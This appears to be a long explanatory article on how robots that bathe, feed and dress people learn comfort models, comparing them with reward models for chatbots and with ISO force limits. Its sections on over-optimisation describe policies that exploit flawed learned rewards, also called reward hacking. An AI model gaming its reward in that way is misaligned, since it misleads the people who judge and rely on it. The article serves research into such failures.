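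Jenamani and colleagues used a robot to feed 13 people who need help with eating, including people with spinal cord injuries, multiple sclerosis and cerebral palsy. Nine of them could not lean forward to take food held outside the mouth. Able-bodied participants in Shaikewitz and colleagues' earlier study had liked that method about as well as in-mouth feeding, so a comfort model fitted to their rankings could have recommended a robot that these nine people can't eat from. The 13 participants generally found the in-mouth robot safe and comfortable, but one called it a little too fast and another too slow, so no single preset speed would have suited both.

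### A comfort threshold for each body part

Madan and colleagues built PrioriTouch for contact along a robot's whole arm. It learns from a person's complaints how much contact they accept. For example, when the robot reaches across someone in bed to wipe their upper arm, its forearm may rest on their abdomen while its elbow presses against their shoulder. Sensors along the robot's arm measure the force at each contact.

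The comfort model consists of one number for each body part $b$, the force $f_b^{\max}$ above which contact there becomes uncomfortable. The discomfort at that body part is

$$J_b = \max(0,\ f_b - f_b^{\max})$$

where $f_b$ is the largest force on it. If the threshold for the abdomen is 35 newtons, a force of 40 newtons gives a discomfort of 5. Forces of 1 and 34 newtons both give zero, although few people would find them equally pleasant. What the model loses in detail it gains in having the zero point that comparisons lack.

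Before anyone has complained, PrioriTouch needs starting values. Madan and colleagues calculate them as

$$f_b^{\max} = 0.7 \times f_b^{\text{pain}} \times S_b$$

The pain limit $f_b^{\text{pain}}$ comes from published biomechanical data. The acceptance ratio $S_b$ comes from the 98-person survey. This ratio is the number of times respondents selected a body part as a place where a robot could touch them, divided by the number for the most often selected part.

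If the pain limit is 100 newtons, for example, the most popular part gets a threshold of 70 newtons. A part with an acceptance of 0.5 gets 35, and one with an acceptance of 0.1 gets 7.

Survey respondents said where they would welcome touch, but the formula uses their answers to set how hard the robot may press, which is a different question. A person may not want a robot to touch their buttocks for reasons of privacy, and pressing more lightly wouldn't address that. Another person may welcome help with a sore shoulder that hurts at 10 newtons, but the formula would give that shoulder a high force threshold because people like being helped there.

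Another problem with dividing by the most popular part is that a change in that part's count alters the thresholds of other parts. If respondents selected the arm 80 times and the abdomen 40 times, the abdomen's acceptance is 0.5. If they had selected the arm 98 times, the abdomen's acceptance would be 0.41 and its threshold would fall from 35 to 29 newtons, even though nobody had changed their answer about the abdomen.

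The respondents also had to imagine the robot. Madan and colleagues showed them a hand-drawn sketch of a humanlike home helper with soft, inflated materials, but the experiments used a standard robot arm covered with sensors. About half of the respondents reported a disability, which makes them more relevant than the students in many robot studies, but none of them had felt the forces they were judging.

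Madan and colleagues therefore use the thresholds, which the robot derived from other people, only as a starting point. Each piece of feedback specifies a body part and a small or large increase or decrease. After a complaint about the stomach, for example, the robot lowers the threshold for the abdomen. If the person says nothing, the robot treats silence as acceptance and leaves the threshold unchanged. That assumption is reasonable for a talkative participant in a laboratory, but the robot would also leave the thresholds unchanged for a patient who is asleep, too polite to complain or unable to speak.

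### Which contact to relieve first

Thresholds alone don't determine how the arm should move. Lifting the elbow off the shoulder may push the forearm harder into the abdomen, and relieving both may take the sponge away from the skin. PrioriTouch settles such conflicts with a strict order of priority. The controller computes the joint torques that would serve each objective by itself and combines them as

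$$\tau = \tau_1 + N_2\,\tau_2 + N_3\,\tau_3 + \cdots$$

Each matrix $N_j$ removes the part of the torque that would disturb any objective higher in the order. If the abdomen comes first, the robot relieves it without compromise, then relieves the shoulder using only movements that don't affect the abdomen, and so on. Every objective uses up some of the arm's freedom to move, so very little may be left for those near the bottom.

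The right order varies from person to person and with the position of the arm. Seven contacts can be put in 5,040 orders, far too many to try, so the system learns the order with a contextual bandit. This is an algorithm that repeatedly looks at the situation, makes a choice and receives a reward for that choice alone. The version here, LinUCB-Rank, fills the list one place at a time. For each body part still available, it computes

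$$\text{score}_b = \theta_b^\top z + \alpha\sqrt{z^\top A_b^{-1} z}$$

The vector $z$ describes the situation: the force on every body part, how far the arm is from its planned path, and which places in the order are already taken. The first term predicts the reward from the learned weights $\theta_b$. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the algorithm adds experience to the matrix $A_b$. The algorithm gives the place in the order to the body part with the highest score.

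LinUCB-Rank keeps a record of the places already taken, unlike the simpler method of scoring every body part once and sorting the scores. Once the abdomen is first, the arm has less freedom, which can change which body part should come second. In simulations with two contacts, the simpler method did about as well as LinUCB-Rank. With more contacts, LinUCB-Rank needed less feedback to find the right order.

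The published pseudocode can't work quite as printed. It ties the weights to the position in the order and uses the same $z$ for every candidate, so all the candidates for a position get the same score. The actual program presumably keeps separate weights for each body part, as in the formula above.

After each attempt, the algorithm receives a two-part reward for each place in the order. The first part is positive if the body part in that place matches the person's complaint, and otherwise is a penalty that depends on how far out of place the body part was. The second part is a penalty for force above the thresholds.

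### Rehearsal in a simulated copy

A bandit learns partly by trying orders that turn out to be bad. On a real patient, a bad order could drive the robot's forearm into the abdomen while it relieved the shoulder. PrioriTouch therefore does its experimenting in a digital twin, a simulated copy of the robot and the person that it builds with a depth camera and software that estimates the person's pose. After a complaint, the robot does the following:

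1. It updates the threshold and records the positions and contacts at that moment.
2. It moves away from the person to a safe position.
3. It sets the twin to the recorded moment.
4. It tries different orders in the twin until the bandit settles on one.
5. It returns to the person and continues with the new order.

The pause averaged 52 seconds and fell to about 30 seconds as the system's estimates improved. Waiting nearly a minute while lying wet in bed is itself uncomfortable, and the comfort model has no term for this discomfort.

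The twin can predict forces and compare them only with the thresholds it has been given. Rehearsal can therefore find an order that keeps every contact below its threshold, but it can't reveal that a threshold is too high. The robot learns that only when the person complains about a real contact. When Madan and colleagues made the twin less accurate, so that the simulated body fit the visible one 75 per cent as well, the system needed only about 12 per cent more feedback.

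In a simulated bed bath with contact on seven body regions, PrioriTouch exceeded the thresholds significantly less often than two alternatives. One kept the order from the survey throughout, and the other moved the region with the worst violation to the top whenever forces went too high. A 2013 controller that plans movements by predicting contact forces produced about three times as many violations as PrioriTouch.

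The people in these tests were also simulated. They complained when a force crossed their threshold, and they named the right body part and size of change. The results show that the algorithm finds a good order quickly if people behave as the model assumes.

### Testing PrioriTouch with people

Madan and colleagues tested how people prefer to put their discomfort with a robot's touch into words. Eleven people aged 21 to 28, without mobility limitations, sat in a wheelchair while the robot's forearm touched their arm, and lay on a bed while the robot touched their lower abdomen. In some trials they described what they felt and where, and in others they asked for a change in force, in newtons. Ten of the eleven preferred describing what they felt, and on average they found it less mentally demanding, less hurried and less irritating.

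This isn't surprising, as few people know what a newton feels like on the stomach. A dial or a pair of buttons for "softer" and "firmer" would have been a stronger alternative to compare against. The experiment also measured only the effort of giving feedback. Because a human operator was working behind the scenes, the experiment did not test whether the robot could interpret "slightly uncomfortable" correctly, or whether two people who use those words want the same reduction.

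Eight other people, none with visible mobility limitations, then compared PrioriTouch with the rule that moves the worst violation to the top. They lay as if unable to move while the robot wiped ground coffee off an arm and a leg. Seven of the eight preferred PrioriTouch. If each person were equally likely to prefer either method, seven or more would choose PrioriTouch about 3.5 per cent of the time.

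The average ratings suggest that comfort was not the main reason:

| Rating (1–5) | Worst violation first | PrioriTouch |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 2.53 | 3.06 |
| Perceived safety | 4.59 | 4.65 |
| Comfort | 4.65 | 4.82 |

Both methods scored close to the top of the scale for safety and comfort, which left little room for improvement. The averages are consistent with 17 ratings per method, in which case the total ratings differ by three points for comfort and one for safety. The gap in task performance is much larger. One participant said that both methods got stuck at first but PrioriTouch did well on its second attempt. People may have preferred PrioriTouch because it cleaned better.

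Both methods also started from the survey's order of body parts, and the study had no condition with different starting thresholds. The study therefore supports learning the order of contacts, but it doesn't establish that 0.7 times the pain limit times acceptance is a comfortable force for anybody. To test the formula, researchers could press on each body part, gently at first and then harder, record the force at which people say the contact becomes unpleasant, and compare it with the calculated threshold. They would need to include people with fragile skin, stiff joints or reduced feeling, whose thresholds are the least likely to match a survey average.

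### Force and complaints in dressing

Dressing also involves long contact, because the sleeve rubs and pulls along the whole arm. Much of the recent research concerns people who can't hold still. *Dressing in Motion* (2026) criticises earlier systems for limiting comfort by assuming a motionless arm, and trains a robot on demonstrations to follow a moving one. *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions* (2025) starts with a policy trained in simulation and refines it with a small amount of real camera and force data. *TACTIC*, a method for controlling contact along a whole robot arm, predicts contact forces and weighs them against progress on the task. All three rely on forces or demonstrations instead of people's reports of comfort, so the robots can learn to pull less hard without learning what a particular person finds uncomfortable.

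Ngo and Soltani Zarrin (2025) come closer to learning a model of comfort. They use information about the person, the robot and the context to estimate how the person perceives physical contact, then use a learned cost function to recommend behaviour that should improve that perception. They evaluated a reduced version of the estimator with data from a user study.

A robot can also respond to complaints without learning from them. *Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing* (Rafiq, James and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that pulls a jacket sleeve up a person's arm and takes typed messages through a chatbot. The robot slows down if the person reports pain and abandons the task if the pain persists. It treats a force of up to 15 newtons as normal and 15 to 35 newtons as a possible snag. Above 35 newtons, it stops and asks whether the person wants to free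 the sleeve, let the robot try, or give up.

These limits draw on 28 trials in which an occupational therapist dressed seven healthy people who held their arms as stroke patients might. Rafiq and colleagues took the participants' comfort into account and expect to refine the limits for older people and stroke patients, but until then the robot uses the same limits for everyone. The robot also measures the force at its gripper, which doesn't show where the fabric is digging in.

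Suppose a woman's elbow hurts every morning as the robot pulls a sleeve over it. Under these rules she has to report the pain each time, typing with her free hand, and the robot slows down only after it has hurt her. A robot that kept a threshold for each body part, as PrioriTouch does, could start the next day with a lower threshold for her elbow. But fixed rules also have an advantage for her, because she knows how the robot will respond to a complaint and that it will stop if the pain continues.

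## How these models differ from reward models for language models

PrioriTouch represents comfort as one number for each body part and can change a number after a single complaint. A chatbot's reward model is usually a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, learned from the judgements of people who rarely use the chatbot themselves. Both trace back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of short clips of simulated robots and video games and asked which clip was better. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 answers. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to written summaries in *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), and Ouyang, Wu and colleagues extended it to instructions of all kinds in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions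 with Human Feedback* (2022).

### How a chatbot learns from comparisons

Ouyang and colleagues took a language model pretrained on a huge amount of text and trained it to imitate answers that people had written. About 40 contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. To build the reward model, they took another pretrained language model and replaced its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single score. They fitted this network with the Bradley-Terry loss.

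A reward model for a language model gets much of its ability from pretraining. A network trained on millions of conversations can already distinguish a polite answer from a rude one, so the human comparisons only have to train it to predict which one people want. A comfort model has no comparable pretraining, because nobody has recorded touch on anything like the scale of written text.

In the last step, reinforcement learning changes the chatbot's policy $\pi$ to maximise

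$$\hat{r}(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer and $\pi_0$ is the policy before this step. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting point. If training makes an answer 100 times as likely as it was, and β is 0.1, the penalty for that answer is 0.46 points.

Human raters no longer supply all of the reward for language models. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues had a language model pick the less harmful of two answers according to written principles. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check the result directly, so in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) DeepSeek-AI rewarded correct final answers and code that passed its tests. It avoided neural reward models for this training because of reward hacking, but still used them for helpfulness and harmlessness, which a computer can't check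 directly.

A bathing robot's reward could be divided in the same way. A sensor can measure whether the sponge's force stayed below 10 newtons, and RABBIT's cameras can detect whether the skin is dry, but the patient still has to judge whether the stroke was pleasant.

### Forty contractors or one patient

Ouyang and colleagues' contractors judged answers on behalf of everyone who would later use the model. When a robot serves one person, that person is usually the judge and supplies far fewer judgements:

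| Study | Who judged | Judgements | Whom the model serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues, chatbot | About 40 contractors | At least 198,000 comparisons | All users |
| Yan and colleagues, parts delivery | The person at the workbench | 60 ratings | That person |
| Tucker and colleagues, LineCoSpar | The wearer | About 30 comparisons | That wearer |
| Liu and colleagues, hip exoskeleton | The wearer | 20 comparisons per walking speed | That wearer |
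| Ramella and colleagues, hip exoskeleton | The wearer | 12 comparisons | That wearer |

The chatbot figure assumes that every ranking contained only four answers, which gives six comparisons per prompt. One wearer would need 6,600 hours to supply as many comparisons at CoSpar's rate of 30 an hour. Comparisons within a ranking overlap heavily, so they carry less information than the same number of separate ones. Even so, the difference is large enough to explain why comfort models are so small.

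Pooling people's judgements is easier to defend for text than for touch. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed about 73 per cent of the time, and a pooled model treats most of the disagreement as noise. When a robot touches people, the differences between their preferences can be what it most needs to learn. If half of all patients strongly prefer firm strokes and the other half strongly prefer light ones, a pooled Bradley-Terry model gives both strokes the same score, even though no patient is indifferent. Pooling would likewise have cancelled out the preferences of the LineCoSpar wearers whose choices followed nearly opposite rules. Pooled data are still useful for a robot's first guess about a new patient, as in PrioriTouch's survey.

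A robot's bad samples can also physically hurt the person rating them. A patient rating a robot's touch has to feel a painful stroke before marking it down. When a language model in training writes a dangerous answer, a contractor marks it down and nobody acts on it. Reading such answers can be distressing, but the contractor can stop reading.

Each kind of rater also misses something. A contractor rating a language model's answers can reread them and look up their claims, but may still prefer a fluent answer with a mistake in it. A patient being bathed by a robot feels each stroke of the sponge only once, can't measure its force, and may have little feeling in the arm. Someone who watches a video of the bath can see where the sponge went but can't feel its pressure.

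The chatbot's penalty for drifting would be a weak restraint on a robot. The policy that maximises the penalised reward gives each answer, or each stroke, a probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\hat{r}(x, y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the starting policy makes a very firm stroke once in 10,000 strokes, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 0.46 points above the others. With β at 0.1, the robot now makes that stroke about once in 100. If the mistake is 0.92 points, the robot makes it about half the time. A larger β makes the increase smaller, but no finite β rules the stroke out. The exoskeleton researchers used a simpler restraint and let the search choose only gaits or torques within bounds set in advance.

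### Over-optimisation

A reward model's errors matter more once a robot starts searching for high scores. Suppose a planner proposes 100 strokes whose true comfort varies with a standard deviation of 1. The model's score is the true comfort plus an independent error with the same standard deviation, so the scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2}$, or about 1.41.

The best of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning stroke has an expected score of 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.5. Comfort and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so each accounts for about 1.8 points of that expected score. If the planner had selected strokes by their true comfort, the winner's expected comfort would have been about 2.5.

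If the planner searches 10,000 strokes, the winner scores about 5.4 and has a true comfort of 2.7. The patient is still better off than with 100 candidates, although the score overstates comfort by more. True comfort keeps rising here because the errors are equally large everywhere, but real models tend to make their worst errors on behaviour unlike anything in their training data.

A different model shows how comfort can fall. This one scores 99 strokes out of 100 perfectly. The hundredth is of a kind that nobody has judged, perhaps one that uses the edge of the sponge holder, and the model gives it a score of 10 although its true comfort is −3. Since the planner picks the highest score, it picks the edge whenever the edge is among the candidates:

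| Strokes searched | Chance that the edge is among them | Average true comfort of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | −0.03 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.1 |
| 100 | 63% | −1.0 |
| 500 | 99% | −3.0 |

Searching for strokes that the model rates highly helps the patient at first but hurts the patient if taken too far. Testing the model on random pairs of strokes would give little warning of this, because the model would pick the more comfortable stroke about 98 per cent of the time.

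Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this pattern in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its choices. As they optimised a policy harder against a smaller model, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell.

Tuning a few gait parameters is less likely to select a behaviour because the reward model overrates it. CoSpar chose among 15 step lengths, and neighbouring lengths feel alike, so the model's errors on them are alike too. If scores stay correlated over about 3 centimetres, the 15 lengths behave more like four independent candidates. With four candidates, and comfort and error varying equally, the winner's score would include only about 0.7 points of error, compared with 1.8 for 100 candidates. A neural policy that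 commands seven joints 50 times a second chooses 1,400 numbers in a four-second movement, so it has far more ways to reach behaviour that nobody has judged.

The exoskeleton wearer also tries the gaits that the model scores highest, so a gait with an inflated score soon gets a bad judgement. If several trials reduce the spread of the error to half the spread of true comfort, error makes up only a fifth of the top gait's score, compared with half when the two spreads are equal. Engineers can test a neural policy for a robot that touches people in the same way, but only if someone is willing to be touched by the robot while it runs the policy.

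### When an accurate reward model teaches the wrong thing

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) shows how a reward model can pass its tests and still fail when a robot optimises it. In two of the three simulated tasks, a robot assists a person by feeding them with a spoon or scratching an itch on their arm. The third task is moving a simple two-jointed arm to a target.

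A program compared the trajectories in place of human judges. It preferred whichever of two trajectories had the higher true reward, which was defined by a handwritten formula for each task. To get both good and bad trajectories, the researchers took a policy that performed the task well and made it act at random some of the time. They fitted a small neural network to the preferences and trained a new policy to maximise the network's score. For comparison, they trained another policy on the true reward.

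| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, the learned reward model gave an average score of 277 to the policy trained on it, but only 124 to the much better policy trained on the true reward. The first policy did worse because the reward model was wrong, not because reinforcement learning failed to find behavior that the model scored highly.

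In the feeding task, the network mistakenly learned to reward movement in one direction instead of closeness to the mouth. Let $y$ be how far the spoon is in front of the mouth, with negative values behind it. A sensible reward increases as $|y|$ decreases and peaks at the mouth. The learned reward increased as $y$ decreased, so it kept rising as the spoon moved past the mouth and behind the person's head. Both rewards rank positions the same way while the spoon is in front of the face. Almost all the training trajectories approached from the front, so the preferences did little to distinguish the two rewards.

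This is an example of causal confusion, in which a model relies on something that occurs alongside the real cause of a preference in the training data. The feeding model had 52,326 comparisons, which is exactly the number of pairs that 324 trajectories can form, so the researchers probably compared every trajectory with every other one. More comparisons would not necessarily have helped, because comparing the same trajectories again can't show that the reward should be lower in places where the spoon has hardly ever been.

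Tien and colleagues also tested a reward model that could not observe the food. The robot trained with it learned to bring the spoon close to the mouth and spill what was on it. It succeeded 4 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent when the reward model could observe everything relevant. (The main feeding experiment reached only 60 per cent, so the results depend heavily on the set-up.) A policy that could not observe the food but was trained on the true reward still succeeded 99 per cent of the time, so the missing information did harm mainly through the reward model. For a bathing robot, this suggests that the reward model should take force as an input even if the controller could manage without it.

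The scratching task shows that including the right measurements may not be enough. A scratch counted only if it touched the itch, moved a certain distance from the previous point of contact and stayed below a maximum force. The inputs contained all the information needed to identify a scratch, but the model did not learn to do so, even with more data or a larger network. Performance improved dramatically when the researchers added a feature that recorded whether a scratch had happened. Someone building a comfort model might similarly do better to supply pressure directly than to rely on a network to derive it from force and contact area.

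Noise in the preferences made the policies much worse, though test accuracy stayed high. One model with a validation accuracy of 99.5 per cent produced worse behaviour than a model with 98.5 per cent that was trained on less data. Human judges are noisy, so a comfort model that predicts held-out ratings well may still produce poor behaviour.

Tien and colleagues tried penalising the policy for leaving the training data and got worse results, although a similar penalty works for chatbots. In chatbot training, the starting policy is available, so the program can compute exactly how likely that policy was to write any answer. Tien and colleagues instead used a second learned network to estimate how far the behaviour had strayed, and the policy learned to exploit errors in that network as well. They still expect that some other form of penalty could work.

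*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) treats this problem as closely related to a known failure in a video game where the coin is always to the right. Agents trained on that game can learn to run right instead of getting the coin.

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained reward models for three simulated manipulation tasks and measured each model's accuracy on trajectories held out from training. More accurate models led to better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. This looks more encouraging than the earlier result from Tien and colleagues, who found that accuracy was a poor guide to performance.

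Both findings can be right. Lee and colleagues compared models at different stages of training, including one with no training on the tasks at all. Their accuracies varied widely, so it's unsurprising that the poor models trained worse policies. Tien's team compared models that were nearly all more than 90 per cent accurate, where the remaining errors matter most. The policies in *RoboReward* had also learned from demonstrations before the reward model was used, which probably kept them closer to familiar behaviour. Accuracy is therefore more useful for rejecting a comfort model than for deciding to let a robot optimise it.

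### Judging behaviour before it happens

One safe way to find a reward model's mistakes is to show people what the robot might do before it does it. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) present a method called ReQueST, which first learns from recorded movements to predict what follows each action. It then uses this learned simulation to generate trajectories, and a person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe.

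ReQueST chooses each invented trajectory by maximising

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

where $J$ measures how useful a judgement of the trajectory would be and $p$ is how plausible the trajectory is. If λ is zero, the trajectories can become incomprehensible. If it is very large, they resemble what the model has already seen. There are four versions of $J$, and the algorithm uses each in turn. They pick out:

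- trajectories on which several copies of the reward model disagree;
- trajectories that the reward model scores very highly;
- trajectories that it scores very low;
- trajectories unlike any that the person has judged.

ReQueST's high-scoring trajectories help expose over-optimisation. If the reward model gives a high score to stroking with the edge of the sponge holder, ReQueST will soon show someone such a stroke, and that person can label it unsafe before the robot tries it on a patient.

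In a simple navigation task, the reward model learned to recognise every unsafe state, and the resulting policy never entered one. Policies from the other methods failed 75 per cent of the time. However, the people were simulated, and the recorded movements came from random exploration, which would not be an acceptable way to collect data with a robot arm beside a bed.

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, replaced both with real people. The task was to collect three apples in a simulated arena without falling off its edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena as safely as they could to supply data for the learned simulation. Contractors spent another 10 hours judging clips of trajectories generated by that simulation, drawing a curve from −1 to 1 to show how good each moment was.

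The resulting policy collected two apples on average. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm collected all three, but fell off the edge more than 900 times while learning. Depending on the size of the arena, ReQueST fell 3 to 20 times less often, and contractors' mistakes caused all of its falls during training. Removing those falls from the data made no significant difference to the policy's safety, so the simulation did not need recordings of accidents.

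This method is harder to apply to touch because people can't feel an imagined stroke. A contractor who sees the imagined view approach the edge knows what is about to happen. A patient watching an imagined sponge cross her arm can see that it is heading for her face and object, but she can't tell whether it would hurt. PrioriTouch's simulated rehearsal worked because the patient's real complaints had already supplied the force thresholds. Imagined strokes are therefore better for finding obvious hazards than for learning how much force is pleasant.

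Rahtz and colleagues also point out that the method relies on dangerous states being preceded by similar but less dangerous states that can be recognised. It would struggle with a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, because there are almost no intermediate states between holding the cup and dropping it. A steadily increasing force gives warning before it becomes dangerous, but fragile skin may tear suddenly.

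Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) present a quicker method, DROPJ, in *Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications*. ReQueST took more than three minutes to generate a single 50-step trajectory on their machine, so they had a person drive inside the learned simulation instead. In a car-racing game, this took about five minutes, and the person deliberately drove on the grass as well as the track.

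The program then shows pairs of clips from these drives. For each pair, the person says whether each clip is safe and, only if both are, which one is better. The method turns the answers into targets for the Bradley-Terry model. A preference between two safe clips has a target of 0.75, which the model matches when the preferred clip scores 1.1 points higher. When only one clip is safe, the target is 1, and the fit keeps improving as the gap between the scores grows. Avoiding danger therefore affects the scores more than driving fast does.

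The best model used 500 comparisons, which took about 66 minutes to answer. The car slowed down for bends and drove on the grass significantly less often than a car trained on preferences without the safety questions, but it also earned significantly fewer points for driving. Many patients would accept a similar loss of performance in a bathing robot in exchange for greater safety.

If both clips are unsafe, however, the target is 0.5, which pushes the model to give them equal scores. When a robot bathes someone, a stroke that leaves a red mark would count as just as bad as one that breaks a bone. A second version of DROPJ lets the person name the most serious hazard and gives each hazard its own weight. But when the researchers lowered the weight for collisions with other cars, the car also hit more potholes, because the collisions pushed it into them.

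Kazantzidis and colleagues derive that the safety answers influence the model more strongly during fitting. They present this as a proof that safety takes priority in the learned reward, but it does not guarantee how the car will drive. The method also needs recordings that include some unsafe behaviour, for which they suggest controlled examples, such as a vehicle stopping gently against a foam barrier. They have not yet tested DROPJ on a physical robot.

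### Language models as judges of touch

*PrefCLM* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) replaces the person who compares trajectories with a group of language models, which in the main experiments is ten copies of GPT-4o. Each model receives a description of the task and the available measurements, and writes a program that scores a whole trajectory. If an expert first compares a few sample trajectories, the system drops programs that disagree too much with the expert.

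PrefCLM combines the programs' scores instead of counting their votes. Suppose one program gives trajectories A and B scores of 80 and 20, and another gives them 45 and 55. A majority vote would be a tie. PrefCLM treats the first program's scores as strong evidence for A and the second's as weak evidence for B. With the paper's settings, the combined belief is about 0.70 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.05 for no decision.

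The method depends on the scores having a meaningful zero, because it divides each program's scores by their sum. Scores of 180 and 120 differ by as much as 80 and 20 but count as a much weaker preference. Negative scores can even reverse the preference. One of the published programs for a walking robot subtracts 100 points for a fall. If a fall scores −90 and a good walk scores 10, dividing both by their sum, −80, makes the fall look better. The published formula has no safeguard against this, though the real system may.

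In simulation, policies usually learned better from a group of programs than from one. On a button-pressing task, policies trained with ten programs succeeded 75 per cent of the time at the end of training, compared with 38 per cent for one program and 64 per cent for twenty. The training used 2,500 comparisons, which would take a person answering at CoSpar's pace 83 hours.

Unlike a judge who sees only pictures, these programs can use force readings. The published example for a feeding robot awards up to 25 of its 100 points for safety:

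$$\text{safety} = 25 \times \left(1 - \text{average of } \min\left(\frac{\text{force}}{5\ \text{N}},\ 1\right)\right)$$

The language model generated the 5-newton limit, and nothing in the code bases it on a measurement of comfort or injury. Shaikewitz and colleagues' in-mouth feeding robot would have aborted at 3 newtons.

The averaging is a bigger worry. The task lasts four seconds, or 200 time steps. A 40-newton jab lasting a tenth of a second takes up five steps, so its penalty is 25 × 5/200, or about 0.6 points. The penalty for a steady touch of half a newton over the whole four seconds is 2.5 points. The program therefore penalises the light touch four times as much as the jab, and it would give a 5-newton jab the same penalty as a 40-newton one. A person who had felt all three would rate the 40-newton jab as the worst.

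Wang and colleagues tested PrefCLM with ten people, aged about 25 on average. Each participant described how they wanted a robot arm to feed them. The robot trained for about two hours, the participant tried or watched the result and commented on it, and the language models revised their programs. After three rounds of comments and a final round of training, the participants compared the robot with two others, without knowing which was which. They were significantly more satisfied with PrefCLM than with a robot trained using a single language model or one that had learned only from a fixed reward.

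The study supports using a group of programs instead of one. It can't show that language models can replace the person being fed, because participants commented throughout and no version of the robot learned from comparisons they made themselves. Participants rated satisfaction and personalisation, but did not separately rate comfort or perceived safety. To protect participants, the researchers pretrained the robot in simulation and kept an emergency switch within their own reach.

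### Can a video show how hard a robot presses?

A vision-language model takes images and text as input, so it can score how well a robot followed an instruction. One existing model could therefore score many different robots. *Large Reward Models* (2026) uses such models to generate rewards while a robot trains. Lee and colleagues test the idea on a large scale, with models that take a complete attempt at a task as input and rate its progress from 1 to 5.

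They tested 22 models on 2,831 attempts by 14 types of robot and found that none did well on every kind of task. They then trained two models of their own on 45,000 scored attempts. These ranked first and fourth, ahead of much larger models. A real robot trained with rewards from one of them did better than with rewards from Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, but not as well as with rewards from people.

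The input is a video and a written instruction, so force affects the score only if it is visible in the video. A sponge pressed hard into a forearm may visibly dent the skin, but a 5-newton stroke and a 20-newton stroke could look the same from across the room, and the robot's arm often hides the point of contact. Wang and colleagues similarly expect judges given only images to miss qualities such as smoothness.

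Lee and colleagues' method of making training data would also leave out painful contact. Most available recordings show robots succeeding, so the researchers created failures from them by changing the instruction paired with a video or by cutting the video off before the robot had finished. Applied to recordings of bed baths, this would produce examples of a robot washing an arm when told to wash a leg, or stopping partway through. It would never produce an example of a robot washing an arm thoroughly but much too hard. Adding force readings to the input wouldn't fix this by itself, because the model would still need examples of baths that got the patient clean but hurt her.

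## How limits on physical harm are set

Safety limits for industrial robots come partly from experiments in which researchers pressed on volunteers until they felt pain. But nobody wants a robot to hurt patients in order to collect data on painful baths.

The limits appear in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2016 for robots that work among people. It includes a mode of operation called power and force limiting, in which a moving robot may touch a person if the force and pressure stay below a maximum for that part of the body. In 2025, ISO copied these limits unchanged into Annex M of ISO 10218-2, its safety standard for industrial robot systems. Zanella and colleagues explain that in the 2025 standard ISO also stopped calling robots themselves "collaborative" and now uses the word only for a whole application.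 A lightweight arm with rounded edges may be safe when it holds a sponge but dangerous when it holds a knife.

Both documents cover industry, so they don't settle what a bathing robot may do, but its designer could reasonably start from their numbers.

### Pressing until it hurts

The main experiment behind the limits took place at the University of Mainz, where Melia and colleagues tested 100 healthy adults at 29 points on the body. They used an algometer, which pushes a small block into the skin and measures the force. They increased the force slowly until the participant reported slight pain, a point called the pain onset.

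*A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022) describes a very similar procedure. The participant held a switch while an experimenter turned a crank, which pushed an aluminium block 14 millimetres square into the body at 1 millimetre per second. When the pressure began to hurt slightly, the participant pressed the switch further and the block sprang back. A computer recorded the force at that moment. The experimenter waited at least 45 seconds before pressing on the same spot again.

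The official limits therefore start from subjective reports, as comfort models do, but the researchers control the conditions much more tightly. Every participant feels the same block at the same speed on the same spot, and answers one question about one sensation. Participants hardly have to rely on memory, because the instrument records the force as they respond. Behrens and colleagues also had participants practice telling pain from discomfort, but they acknowledge that some may still have stopped too early or too late, and that emotions can shift a person's pain threshold.

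A limit set at pain onset sounds like a force that hurts nobody, but most participants would have felt pain before reaching it. The official pressure limits sit at the 75th percentile of people's thresholds, so three quarters of people report pain at a lower pressure. Behrens and colleagues chose the same percentile for the new limits they propose. They fitted this curve to each point on the body:

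$$P(\text{pain by force } f) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\ln f - \beta_0 - \beta_1 x)/\alpha}}$$

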